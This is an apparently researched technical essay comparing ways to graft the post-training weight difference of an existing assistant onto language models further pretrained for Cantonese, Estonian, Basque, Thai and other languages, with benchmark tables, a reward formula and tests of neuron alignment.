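Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, added two such deltas to Qwen3 models that they had pretrained further on text from Hong Kong. They then post-trained the resulting models in three more stages and recorded each stage's cost and effects. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but good written Cantonese is scarce because formal writing in Hong Kong uses Written Chinese, which resembles Mandarin. The team found no Cantonese reasoning data to train on, so borrowing a delta was an obvious option.

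The smaller model, Qwen3 8B, can answer with or without reasoning. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the chat template switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model responds directly. The larger model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the version used as the donor has 30.5 billion weights, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and that the router picks 8 of 128 experts.

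### Pretraining on Hong Kong text

The corpus had 784 million tokens. Web pages in Written Chinese made up 27.5% of it and web pages in Cantonese only 5.4%. Another 17.1% was web fiction, the only source with long stretches of Cantonese. English replay, included to limit forgetting, made up 20.9%. Training ran for 2.79 passes, or about 2.2 billion tokens. The team did not change the vocabulary, so the deltas covered every token.

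Cheng and colleagues infer that this changed the models only lightly, because the norm (overall length) of the weights shrank by just 0.085% in the 8B model and 0.044% in the 30B model. But weights can move much further than the change in their norm suggests. Moving them by 3% of their original norm, at right angles to their starting position, would increase the norm by only 0.045%, so the real drift could be many times larger than the reported figures.

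For the 30B model, the team tried eight learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They scored the resulting models on the multiple-choice parts of a benchmark introduced by an overlapping team in *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). These parts cover MMLU in English, MMLU in Cantonese, Hong Kong culture, the sounds and characters of Cantonese, and local academic and professional exams. The average weights the five categories equally.

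| Peak learning rate | Training loss | Average score | English MMLU | Sounds and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 1.83 | 67.69 | 81.33 | 35.5 |
| 0.00001 | 1.69 | 68.21 | 80.91 | 35.5 |
| 0.000015 | 1.66 | 68.47 | 80.78 | 37.0 |
| 0.00003 | 1.59 | 67.35 | 80.43 | 33.0 |
| 0.00004 | 1.55 | 67.03 | 80.25 | 32.5 |
| 0.00005 | 1.52 | 67.65 | 79.97 | 36.0 |

Higher rates fitted the corpus better but mostly gave worse scores. The loss was measured on the training text, which the model saw almost three times, so a low loss partly reflects memorisation. The exact ranking of the rates is less certain than the trend, because the sounds-and-characters category has only 200 questions but counts for a fifth of the average. Nine of those questions account for 0.9 of the 1.44 points between the best and worst rates. Without that category, the average still falls from 76.4 at the lowest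 rate to 75.6 at the highest.

The team chose a rate of 0.000015 based on these scores, all measured before adding the delta. The best rate for a base isn't necessarily the best for the assistant built from it, especially if higher rates also move the base further from the donor.

### Adding the deltas

| Model | Original base | Donor | Gain | Drifted base | With delta | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
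| 8B | 63.07 | 67.36 | 4.29 | 65.12 | 69.51 | 4.39 |
| 30B-A3B | 67.69 | 76.30 | 8.61 | 68.47 | 74.36 | 5.89 |

The 8B delta added as much to the drifted base as it had to the original. The new model beat its donor by 2.15 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 3.18%. About four-fifths of the improvement came from the culture questions, where the score rose from 57.94 to 66.67, or 22 more correct answers out of about 250.

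The 30B delta lost about a third of its effect, and the resulting model scored 1.94 points (2.55% relative) below the donor. The largest drop was on English MMLU, from 86.65 to 80.71. In about 4% of the responses on that test, the model kept reasoning instead of closing the reasoning block and choosing a letter. If the donor was as accurate on those questions as on the rest, the unfinished responses account for about 3.5 of the 5.9 points lost, and the other 2.4 must have come from wrong answers in responses that finished.

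Reasoning models are prone to looping even without weight arithmetic. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops in Qwen3-8B were full of fresh starts such as "Let me try". In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a student model that had learned from a stronger teacher got stuck in a loop on a probability problem. When the teacher continued from the text just before the loop, it made substantial progress. A loop can therefore be a sign that a model copied a skill imperfectly. A delta on a changed base is also an imperfect copy of its donor, but nobody has traced the Cantonese model's loops to that.

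Cheng and colleagues suspect the router is the cause, because after the addition it may send English tokens to experts that continued pretraining had changed with Chinese text. A router either selects an expert or doesn't, so a slight shift in its scores can also swap one expert for another. They propose recording which experts handle English and Cantonese before and after each step, but have not done so.

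The choice of donor may also be a cause. The 8B delta came from the hybrid assistant, whereas the 30B delta came from a later release, Thinking 2507. Simon Willison (2025) reported its release on 30 July and noted that Alibaba had reversed its April design by splitting reasoning and non-reasoning into separate models. Qwen's model card describes three more months of work on reasoning and lists both pretraining and post-training as the model's training stages.

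Cheng and colleagues write that they subtracted the "official base weights", but they don't name the checkpoint for the 30B model. The most likely candidate is the Qwen3 30B-A3B base, which they had pretrained further. In that case the sum is Thinking 2507 plus the Hong Kong update, by the same algebra as in the Llama 3 news experiment. But the difference would also include any pretraining that Alibaba did between the two releases, and the donor may have been further from the base than in the 8B case. Comparing the two sizes therefore can't show how much of the loss came from the mixture-of-experts design.

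### Reasoning in the donor's language

The grading program looks only for a letter, so none of these scores depend on the language in which a model reasons. The *HKCanto-Eval* paper calls multiple-choice questions insufficient for judging how well a model writes, and adds translation and summarising tasks that are not included in the average above.

To examine the models' reasoning, Cheng and colleagues gave them a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, translated into Cantonese, with a standing instruction to use Hong Kong Cantonese. Both donors and both new models correctly answered 18 dollars. But the 8B donor and the new 8B model with its delta reasoned in Mandarin-style Chinese and simplified characters, starting with almost the same words. Simplified script uses the same character for "only" and for the word that counts eggs, while Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong use a different character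 for each. Across eight test prompts, 19% of the Chinese characters in the new 8B model's reasoning were simplified. The 30B model used no simplified characters and started in Cantonese, but later drifted into Written Chinese.

Llama 2's delta had similarly shifted replies from Chinese into English. The Cantonese model's final answers were mostly in the right script, so a user who hides the reasoning might never notice the problem. Multiple-choice scores would not have revealed it, however large the test.

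### Post-training again

The team's next three stages were meant to add Cantonese reasoning and translation between Cantonese and Written Chinese, which the donors lacked. The reasoning lengths below are averages over the eight test prompts. The hours for continued pretraining are on Google TPUs and the rest are on Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the two aren't directly comparable.

| Stage | 8B score | 30B score | 8B reasoning (tokens) | 30B reasoning (tokens) | 8B chip-hours | 30B chip-hours |
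|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 65.12 | 68.47 | – | – | 103 | 199 |
| Delta added | 69.51 | 74.36 | 468 | 1,442 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.99 | 61.90 | 26 | 158 | 47 | 107 |
| Preference training | 59.18 | 64.17 | 332 | 322 | 14 | 115 |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 73.16 | 232 | 155 | 441 | 1,256 |

Supervised fine-tuning did far more harm than adding the delta had. It used 74,865 examples, and most of their Cantonese reasoning was machine-translated. The team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's examples, leaving an empty block in its place, to preserve the model's non-reasoning mode. The model overlearned the empty block because it was very easy to predict. When the team later sampled four replies to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the replies contained no reasoning.

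The 30B model still reasoned, but its training examples had taught it to write short traces in Cantonese. Those traces averaged 138 tokens in the translation data and 699 elsewhere. On the test prompts, its reasoning shrank to about a tenth of its former length, but on the benchmark, a quarter of its responses ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one algebra question, it reached the correct answer within 7,000 tokens and then kept rechecking it until almost 16,000. Fine-tuning raised the share of English MMLU responses that hit the limit to 33.7%, about eight times the rate for the model with the delta alone.

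For preference training, the team had Gemini 3.5 Flash score responses from the fine-tuned models and built about 12,000 to 15,000 pairs from the scores. The training restored half of the 8B model's lost points, mainly because it filled the reasoning block again. The 30B model regained only 2.27 points, although the share of MMLU responses that hit the limit fell to 7.9%.

The pairs also favoured longer answers, which trained the models to ignore an instruction to reply with just a letter. With the delta alone, 99% of replies followed the instruction, but this fell to 70% after fine-tuning and 10% after preference training. The scoring program then missed some correct answers, as happened with GSM8K's answer marker after Llama 3 was trained on news. The scores from the later stages therefore understate how many questions the models answered correctly, by an unknown amount.

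The last stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = m × g × (½t + ½a)

where t is the score for the task and a rewards such things as clear steps and a suitable length. The factor g is 1 if the reply starts with exactly one non-empty reasoning block and 0 otherwise. For a Cantonese prompt, m is 1 for Cantonese in traditional characters, 0.1 for Written Chinese and 0 for English. It also falls to 0 as the share of simplified characters rises to 20%. A correct and well-presented solution in Written Chinese therefore earns 0.1, while a wrong but well-presented one in Cantonese earns 0.5. Had the team added the language score to the other terms instead of multiplying by it, a model could have made up for the wrong language with correct answers.

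After this stage, both models reasoned and answered in Cantonese. The 30B model scored 73.16, 1.20 points below the version with the delta alone and 3.14 below the donor. The 8B model scored 6.71 points below its version with the delta.

Some of the shortfall may come from working in Cantonese. Partway through reinforcement learning, the 30B model solved 63.1% of mathematics problems in English but 38.4% of the same problems in Cantonese, though translation errors may have widened the gap. The final model's reasoning is also much shorter than the donor's, since the reward favoured blocks of 100 to 1,300 characters.

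Successful runs of the three later stages took 502 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 1,478 for the 30B model. Three failed attempts at reinforcement learning on the 30B model used about 775 more. These stages improved the benchmark results less than adding the delta had, though the addition required no training. They did give the models Cantonese reasoning and translation, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

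Much of the reinforcement learning went into repairing damage from the fine-tuning, so the team might have done better to skip fine-tuning for the 30B model. With the delta alone, that model already began its reasoning in Cantonese at least some of the time, so reinforcement learning would have had some Cantonese reasoning to reward. The 8B model reasoned mostly in simplified characters and probably needed some Cantonese examples before reinforcement learning. The retained share is unknown because these runs started from the models with the deltas rather than from the drifted bases, so they don't count as direct post-training.

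### Reasoning deltas in Japanese and Thai

A small Japanese experiment also found that reasoning ability can survive the addition. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtracted Qwen-32B from s1-32B, a model that had learned to reason from 1,000 examples. They added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model with the same architecture, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

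| Model | Correct in Japanese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO with delta, scale factor 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| EZO with delta, 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| EZO with delta, 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| EZO with delta, 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Donor (s1-32B) | 9 | 14 |

The lead over the donor is one problem in Japanese and two in English from a single run, so the steady rise with the scale factor is more convincing. The generous grading rule counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a long chain of reasoning contains many numbers, so this rule favours models that write more. EZO had trained on Japanese instructions rather than just raw text, so it is a weak test of drift from continued pretraining. Oguchi and colleagues didn't measure which language the models reasoned in.

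Their gains are larger than some from transfers within English. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by subtracting a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model from one also trained with reinforcement learning on the same problems. Adding the difference to the standard assistants raised GSM8K scores from 45.1% to 47.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 55.3% to 58.9% at 7 billion, again in single runs. The donor's reasoning training was much narrower than that of s1-32B or Qwen3, so there was less to transfer.

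In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) merged the Thai assistant Typhoon2 70B with a DeepSeek reasoning model by taking a weighted average of the two, both from the Llama 3 family. The merged model produced a proper reasoning block in only 65% of its replies and solved 20% of the AIME problems in Thai. When they fine-tuned the Thai model on about 24,000 reasoning examples before merging, these figures rose to 99.9% and 46.6%. Fine-tuning without merging reached only 16.6% on AIME, so most of the ability came from the merge.

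The Thai team also found a way to limit replies in the wrong language. With 75% of the weight on the DeepSeek model in every layer, 59.8% of replies met their standard for natural Thai. Reducing that weight gradually to 12.5% over the last third of the layers raised the share to 87.6%, while the average score on reasoning tests fell by about one to three points. The later layers seem to matter more for the language of the reply than for the reasoning, so varying the scale factor by layer may work better than using one for the whole network. However, the Thai examples kept their reasoning in English, so this result applies only to the language of the answers.

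## Estonian after 48 billion tokens

The Cantonese team added a delta first and then ran its own post-training, which lowered the models' benchmark scores. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) reversed the order for Estonian. They ran new post-training on two base models that had been pretrained further, then added the old deltas, and both models improved.

The team started from the 8-billion-parameter bases of Llama 3.1 and of Apertus, a Swiss model that covers many more languages. Continued pretraining ran for 47.9 billion tokens on Llama and 48.8 billion on Apertus, but only about 19% of the text was Estonian. English textbook-style articles made up 29%, mathematics 21%, requests paired with responses 16% and code 14%. Much of this non-Estonian text served as replay. Meta doesn't publish Llama's pretraining data, so the team approximated it from the company's description.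 They also kept the original vocabulary, partly because that makes merging easier.

The 48 billion tokens include requests and responses, which make the base model somewhat more like an assistant before post-training begins. This makes the test easier than it would be with 48 billion tokens of raw text.

Supervised fine-tuning used 766,000 examples, about 82% of them purely English, and DPO used a public set of human preferences. The two stages took 266 GPU-hours, compared with 10,592 for Llama's continued pretraining. The model card, tartuNLP's *Llama 3.1 EstLLM 8B 1125 Instruct*, confirms that the delta went on last. Apart from the embeddings, which the team left out of the merge, the finished Llama model is

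θ_new = θ_drifted + Δ_new + ½Δ

where Δ_new is the change from the new post-training and Δ is Meta's delta. Half strength gave the best results.

| Model | Estonian IFEval | Estonian average | English IFEval | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, new post-training | 51.7 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama, with old delta too | 61.4 | 63.9 | 81.7 | 66.5 |
| Apertus, new post-training | 46.7 | 54.7 | 66.4 | 54.1 |
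| Apertus, with old delta too | 56.1 | 58.6 | 71.0 | 59.0 |

The gains of more than nine points on Estonian IFEval are too large to be chance. On English IFEval, the new post-training had left Llama almost six points below Meta's own assistant, which scores 81.1, and the delta closed that gap. Apertus had fallen further below its original assistant's 78.1, and the delta recovered only about two-fifths of the loss. The paper discusses the choice of scale factor only for Llama, and a different factor might have worked better for Apertus.

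The TruthfulQA score didn't recover at all. In English, Meta's assistant scores 52.4, the newly post-trained Llama model scores 36.6, and the same model with the delta scores 36.4. On the other five English tests, the model with the delta averages slightly more than Meta's assistant, so TruthfulQA accounts for all of the remaining gap between them.

Dorkin and colleagues also had 74 students, nearly all native speakers of Estonian, compare models on two-turn conversations about planning, writing, mathematics and logic. The students significantly preferred the Llama model with the delta in every category, including fluency and grammar. This is surprising because Meta's assistant is poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the delta carries instruction-following and reasoning behavior that doesn't depend on the language. Students may also have rated the Estonian more generously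 when the answer was better.

Ratings from a public website where visitors compared anonymous models give weaker support. The version with the delta scored 1384 and the version without it scored 1376, with margins of error of about 40 to 50 points. The paper gives the two different ranks, but the 8-point difference is well within those margins.

The experiment shows that an old delta can still add something after fresh post-training, as Huang and colleagues had found in Chinese. The team never added the delta directly to the drifted base, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have been enough alone. A longer post-training run might also have supplied everything the delta did, since the team fine-tuned for a single pass and didn't try to optimise the data mix.

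### The delta alone in Basque

In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) ran the missing comparison in Basque. Their drifted base was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) describe in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*. It was further pretrained on 7.2 billion tokens, from four passes over about 1.5 billion tokens of Basque and 300 million of English. The scale factor was 1, according to the Hugging Face model card *Llama eus 8B DIPLomA*.

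The alternative was to fine-tune either the drifted base or Meta's assistant on 261,000 examples machine-translated into Basque, with some English mixed in. Native speakers judged replies to 100 ordinary instructions and 100 harmful requests in Basque, and a professional translator judged the language. GPT-4o judged the English replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Model | Instructions, Basque | Language quality, Basque | Safety, Basque | Instructions, English | Safety, English |
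|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 15 | 37 | 7 | 81 | 94 |
| Meta's assistant, fine-tuned | 45 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 90 |
| Drifted base, fine-tuned | 42 | 76 | 5 | 63 | 15 |
| Drifted base with delta | 69 | 79 | 55 | 76 | 94 |

The delta alone beat both kinds of fine-tuning by more than 20 points on Basque instructions. The paper gives no score for the untuned drifted base on this test. If that score were zero, the retained share would be 69/42, or 164%, and any higher score would increase the share. As in Chinese, weak fine-tuning inflates the figure. The fine-tuning was a single round on machine-translated examples without preference training, but that is roughly what a small research group can afford, so the comparison is fair for such a group.

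Of nine delta strengths tested from 0 to 1, the model followed instructions best at full strength but predicted held-out Basque text most accurately at 0.6. Lowering the strength to 0.6 also raised the language-quality score from 79 to 88, so a full delta seems to make the Basque somewhat worse. This may be one reason why half strength was enough in Estonian, where the new post-training had already taught the model many assistant behaviors.

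The method also worked in Welsh and Swahili, with GPT-4o as the judge. Compared with Meta's assistant, it raised the success rate on instructions from 11% to 73% in Welsh and from 12% to 61% in Swahili, with no loss in English. In Basque, GPT-4o scored the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the delta at 72%, a 3-billion model at 40% and a 1-billion model at 9%. Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, scored 52%, higher than the 3-billion model, so size isn't the only factor. These results fill part of the gap on small models that Jindal and colleagues left.

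Safety carried over less completely than the ability to follow instructions. With the delta, the model was as safe in English as Meta's assistant, but only 55% of its replies to harmful Basque requests were judged safe. After fine-tuning, the figure was 5%, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained few refusals. Dorkin and colleagues didn't test safety in Estonian, and they warn against assuming that their model inherits it.

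### Training the assistant instead

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested another alternative, training the finished assistant on the new language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions. To avoid bringing in knowledge from a stronger model, they had Meta's assistant write the English instructions and responses, then translated them into Basque with their own model.

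About 1,680 Basque speakers made 12,890 comparisons between the resulting models. Scores centre on 1,000.

| Starting model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | none | 722 |
| Meta's assistant | Basque text | 942 |
| Meta's assistant | Basque text with instructions in both languages | 1,050 |
| Base already trained on Basque | instructions in both languages | 1,008 |
| Original base | Basque text with instructions in both languages | 1,025 |

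Training the assistant worked best, as long as the data included instructions. With Basque text alone, the assistant's score on English school mathematics fell from 87.2 to 68.4, but when the data also included both sets of instructions, it fell only to 84.8. An assistant's own output can therefore substitute for the post-training data that its developer keeps private.

The advantage over teaching the language first is small, though. On the paper's scale, a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

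1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

so a lead of 42 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Sainz and colleagues didn't test a delta. *Merge and Conquer*, from the same research centre, compared one of their jointly trained assistants with merged models. Its version of task arithmetic adds the language update to the assistant, which at full strength is the same sum as adding the delta to the drifted base.

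| Llama 3.1 8B in Basque | IFEval | Multiple-choice tests | Translation into Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 40.2 | 49.3 | 7.2 |
| Assistant trained on Basque text and instructions | 46.8 | 61.8 | 15.0 |
| Language update and delta added | 50.7 | 61.5 | 13.6 |

Simple addition gave the best IFEval score and came close to joint training on the other tests. For Basque, the delta alone has scored higher than modest fine-tuning and at least as well as training the assistant. Nobody has compared it with a full new round of post-training, or checked whether fine-tuning the Basque base before adding the delta would have raised the score, as the Estonian results suggest it might.

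The same paper shows how much the outcome can vary across languages and models. Its base models were trained on 3.4 to 3.8 billion tokens of each of four languages, plus about 300 million of English, and tested on IFEval in those languages.

| Model | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 40.2 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both updates added | 50.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
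| Qwen3 8B assistant | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, both updates added | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

Llama gained 10 points in Basque and lost 24 in Galician, while Qwen3 lost nothing in any language. The paper's main results look worse for Qwen3 because they use a weighted average of the models instead of addition. With averaging, Qwen3's mean score over the four languages was 58.2, compared with 72.7 with addition. Much of that difference arises because averaging dilutes the delta, not because of drift.

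The two safety tests in Basque also disagree, which makes either one hard to interpret. Sarasua and colleagues rated 7% of the replies from Meta's 8-billion-parameter assistant as safe. Sainz and colleagues found harmful replies to 8% of their prompts, which implies that 92% were safe. They explain that the model barely understands Basque and gives muddled but harmless answers. Sarasua and colleagues gave their judges a separate label for replies that were impossible to assess, so muddled answers may not have counted as safe. Some of the 45% of replies that failed with the delta may also have been useless rather than dangerous.

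### What replay protects

Dorkin and colleagues also trained a version of Llama on Estonian alone, then added the delta. This model was trained on about 8.6 billion tokens, less than a fifth as many as the model trained on the full mix, but it did much worse in English. Its average was 45.2, compared with 66.5 for the full-mix model, and its GSM8K score was 48.7, compared with 77.3. The gap was smaller on English IFEval, where it scored 66.9, compared with 81.7.

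More tokens clearly didn't mean more damage here, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of replay. The full mix also contained a lot of math and many instruction examples, so the model trained on it may have learned new skills as well as kept old ones. The Estonian-only base also did worse than the full-mix base before post-training. But the paper scores its post-trained version only with the delta, so it's unclear whether the delta added less to it. Part of that version's low average probably reflects formatting, since it got 24% on GlobalPIQA, a two-option test where guessing would give about 50%.

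The Basque study is a cleaner test because it added the same delta to two bases without any other post-training. One base had trained on Basque text with English replay, and the other on the Basque text alone. GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Continued pretraining | Instructions, Basque | Instructions, English | Safety, Basque | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque with English | 72 | 76 | 62 | 94 |
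| Basque only | 70 | 10 | 72 | 72 |

Without replay, the model almost stopped following English instructions, but the delta worked about as well in Basque as it did with replay. The 10-point difference in Basque safety could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 prompts. The English failures may have more than one cause, because a model trained only on Basque might also answer English requests in Basque.

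The Estonian students' judgements fit this pattern. The students had no significant overall preference between the models trained with and without replay, and favoured replay only for following instructions across two turns. A developer who wants an assistant for one language may need less replay than benchmark averages suggest, if nobody will use it in English.

Token counts and learning rates are poor predictors of which of these bases could still use an old delta. The Basque base that Sarasua and colleagues used had trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in *Merge and Conquer*, and on about twice as many tokens. The delta still produced by far the best Basque assistant in their comparison, while the more gently trained Galician version of the same Llama model lost two-fifths of its IFEval score.

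## Whether drift misaligns neurons in community versions of Llama 3.1

Token counts and learning rates didn't predict which Basque and Galician models could still use Meta's delta, so some other feature of drift probably matters more. One candidate is the order of the neurons. A delta changes weights in particular positions, so it works only if the neuron in each position still has the same function. If continued pretraining shuffled the neurons, the old delta would change the wrong ones. Tests on community versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the neurons stay in order, even after about 200 billion more tokens.

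### Two neurons in the wrong order

A neuron in a feed-forward layer has incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights, which determine how its response affects the next layer. If two neurons swap places and take both sets of weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, write this as

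W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing ones, and P is a permutation matrix, which changes the order of the rows it multiplies.

A toy network scores how strongly an assistant should refuse a request. Neuron A outputs 1 if the request is about weapons, and neuron B outputs 1 if it is about cooking. Post-training adds 3 to the outgoing weight in the first position, which is neuron A's, so the delta is (3, 0).

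| Network | Order | Outgoing weights | Refusal score, weapons | Refusal score, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Base with delta | A, B | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Reordered base | B, A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Reordered base with delta | B, A | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Reordered base with reordered delta | B, A | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

The two bases behave identically, but adding the same delta makes one refuse questions about weapons and the other refuse recipes. Reordering the delta to match the new base's neuron order fixes the problem completely.

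Each of the 32 feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so the number of possible neuron orders in a single layer has more than 53,000 digits. Two models trained separately would almost never end up with the same order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reordered the units of one image classifier to match those of another trained independently. The straight line between the two models' weights then had no loss barrier, so they met the test for linear mode connectivity. Rinaldi and colleagues extended the method to transformers and used it to carry a task update from one release of a model to another.

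A model that trains further, by contrast, starts with its neurons in the old order. Two unrelated weight vectors of the same length are about 1.41 times that length apart, so two such neurons could trade places only if each moved by about 141% of its own length. The stretches of pretraining that Shiromani measured in Olmo-3 moved the weights by 37 to 38%. A swap would also leave the loss unchanged, so training wouldn't push the neurons toward one.

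### The test on Llama 3.1

*merge-accuracy*, a dataset released on Hugging Face in 2026, tests this on four community versions of Llama 3.1 8B from three groups: Swallow (Japanese), Typhoon 2 (Thai) and SEA-LION (Indonesian). For each version, a program searched for the ordering of neurons and attention heads that best matched the original base. In every layer of all four, the best match was the existing order. Realigning the delta before adding it therefore produced exactly the same model, bit for bit, as adding it without realignment.

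The full search took 27 minutes for each of the four models. A quicker screen, taking 44 seconds, covered ten more derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, including specialist models, assistants and a safety model. Their neurons were also all still in the original order. The release gives a total of 13 derivatives rather than 14, so one model may be in both groups.

To confirm that the method could detect reordering, the experimenters randomly reordered the neurons and heads in a copy of one community model, which left its answers unchanged. The scores are for strict IFEval.

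| Model | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Community model without the delta | 17.5 |
| Scrambled copy with the delta | 11.0 |
| Scrambled copy with the delta realigned | 35.5 |
| Unscrambled model with the delta | 37.5 |

On the scrambled copy, the delta lowered the score, and realignment recovered nine-tenths of the normal gain. All four scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 prompts instead of IFEval's full 541. If so, the last two scores differ by only four prompts, which means little, and chance could occasionally produce a fall as large as the one from 17.5% to 11.0%. The rise from 11.0% to 35.5% is far too large to be chance.

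*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports a similar control. The experiment reordered the channels that carry signals between the layers of Llama 2 7B, flipped the signs of some of them, and trained the relabelled copy on code for 50 steps. The loss barrier between the copy and the original was 6.14. Correcting both the order and the signs removed the barrier, but correcting only the order raised it to 7.69.

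A partly correct realignment can therefore be worse than none, and *merge-accuracy* documents a software error of this kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the eight sets of keys and values is shared by four of the 32 query heads, so a valid reordering has to keep each group of four together. A merging library moved the query heads but not the keys and values, which broke the model. A researcher who used that library on Llama could easily conclude that realignment itself is harmful.

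The source is a dataset with a short summary rather than a full paper, and the organisation behind it, Cross-Mergeability, lists a single member. The experimenters wrote their own scoring code because the standard software wasn't available. In a check on another model, their code gave 84.6% on a science test where the published score is 86.5%. These are good reasons to treat the IFEval scores as approximate. The finding about neuron order depends much less on scoring, and anyone can verify it by downloading and comparing the weights.

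Independent measurements also suggest that neurons stay aligned, at least during post-training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight base models with their assistants using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average was above 0.99 for every pair. When Wang shuffled the 8,960 feed-forward neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the layer's output stayed the same but its feed-forward similarity to the assistant fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

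Heavier continued pretraining changes the weights far more. For the Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained further from the general base, Wang found similarities of 0.53 to 0.75. These are much too high for a complete shuffle, but a partial one is still possible, because a layer in which half the neurons had swapped places and the rest hadn't moved would score about 0.5. Nobody seems to have run the full matching search on these models.

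The Coder and Math models had also lost their linear connection to the base. When Wang moved the layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter versions towards the base's weights, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats per token, but it barely rose for most assistants. Some of the Coder and Math increase may come from a mismatch between the moved layers and each derivative's own embeddings and output matrix, which the test seems to have left unchanged. Still, an old delta could fail on models like these because the weights have moved so far, even if the neurons have not been reordered.

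### The model that didn't improve

The plain delta raised the instruction-following score well above the community model's own in three of the four cases. The summary doesn't identify the fourth model or the one that failed, but we can still infer something useful from the token counts of the three named models.

Swallow was trained on about 200 billion tokens of Japanese and English text, mathematics and code, according to tokyotech-llm's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.1*. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports 200 billion tokens, of which 55% was in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% code. The Thai model had much less data. For *Typhoon 2*, Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024) collected about 17 billion tokens of Thai and made half of the training mix English, which would come to roughly 34 billion tokens if little of the text was repeated. They trained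 on a sample of that mix and don't give its size.

Only one model failed, so the delta must have worked on at least one of the two that had trained on about 200 billion further tokens, four times as many as the Estonian model.

SEA-LION is a plausible candidate for the failure because of where its training began. Ng and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, not the base. If D is the change from their further pretraining, adding the delta gives

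θ_new = (θ_post + D) + αΔ = θ_base + D + (1 + α)Δ

At full strength, this model contains two copies of Meta's post-training. Whether that is too much depends on how much of the first copy D had already undone. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed, as measured by Ng and colleagues.

| Model | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 16.2 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
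| Meta's assistant | 77.1 | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Assistant after 200 billion tokens | 25.7 | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 77.1 | 76.2 | 67.0 |
| Finished SEA-LION assistant | 84.8 | 85.7 | 76.0 |

Further pretraining left between 16% and 26% of the assistant's lead over the base. Part of the apparent loss may come from the test format, because the paper reports assistants separately from models without post-training. The remaining lead may not come from Meta's post-training, although Ng and colleagues attribute it to that. When they gave a Gemma 2 base model similar training, its scores rose even more in all three languages, including from 4.8% to 25.7% in Indonesian.

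If the first copy of the delta had stopped working, adding a second might do no harm and could even restore the lost behaviour. But a small movement in a direction where the loss curves sharply can ruin the behaviour even when the weights keep most of the change. A second copy would then push the rest of the weights too far. Adding the delta at several strengths to versions of SEA-LION trained from the base and from the assistant would show whether a second copy helps or harms.

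Fine-tuning took a lot of compute by comparison. Ng and colleagues used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, and their post-training of Llama took 1,024 GPU-hours in total, including preference training and several merges. Two of the merges added Meta's original assistant back in. The first of these, which also added two other Llama-based assistants, raised instruction-following in Thai from 67% to 78% but lowered the average score on Tamil language tasks from 46.6% to 35.4%.

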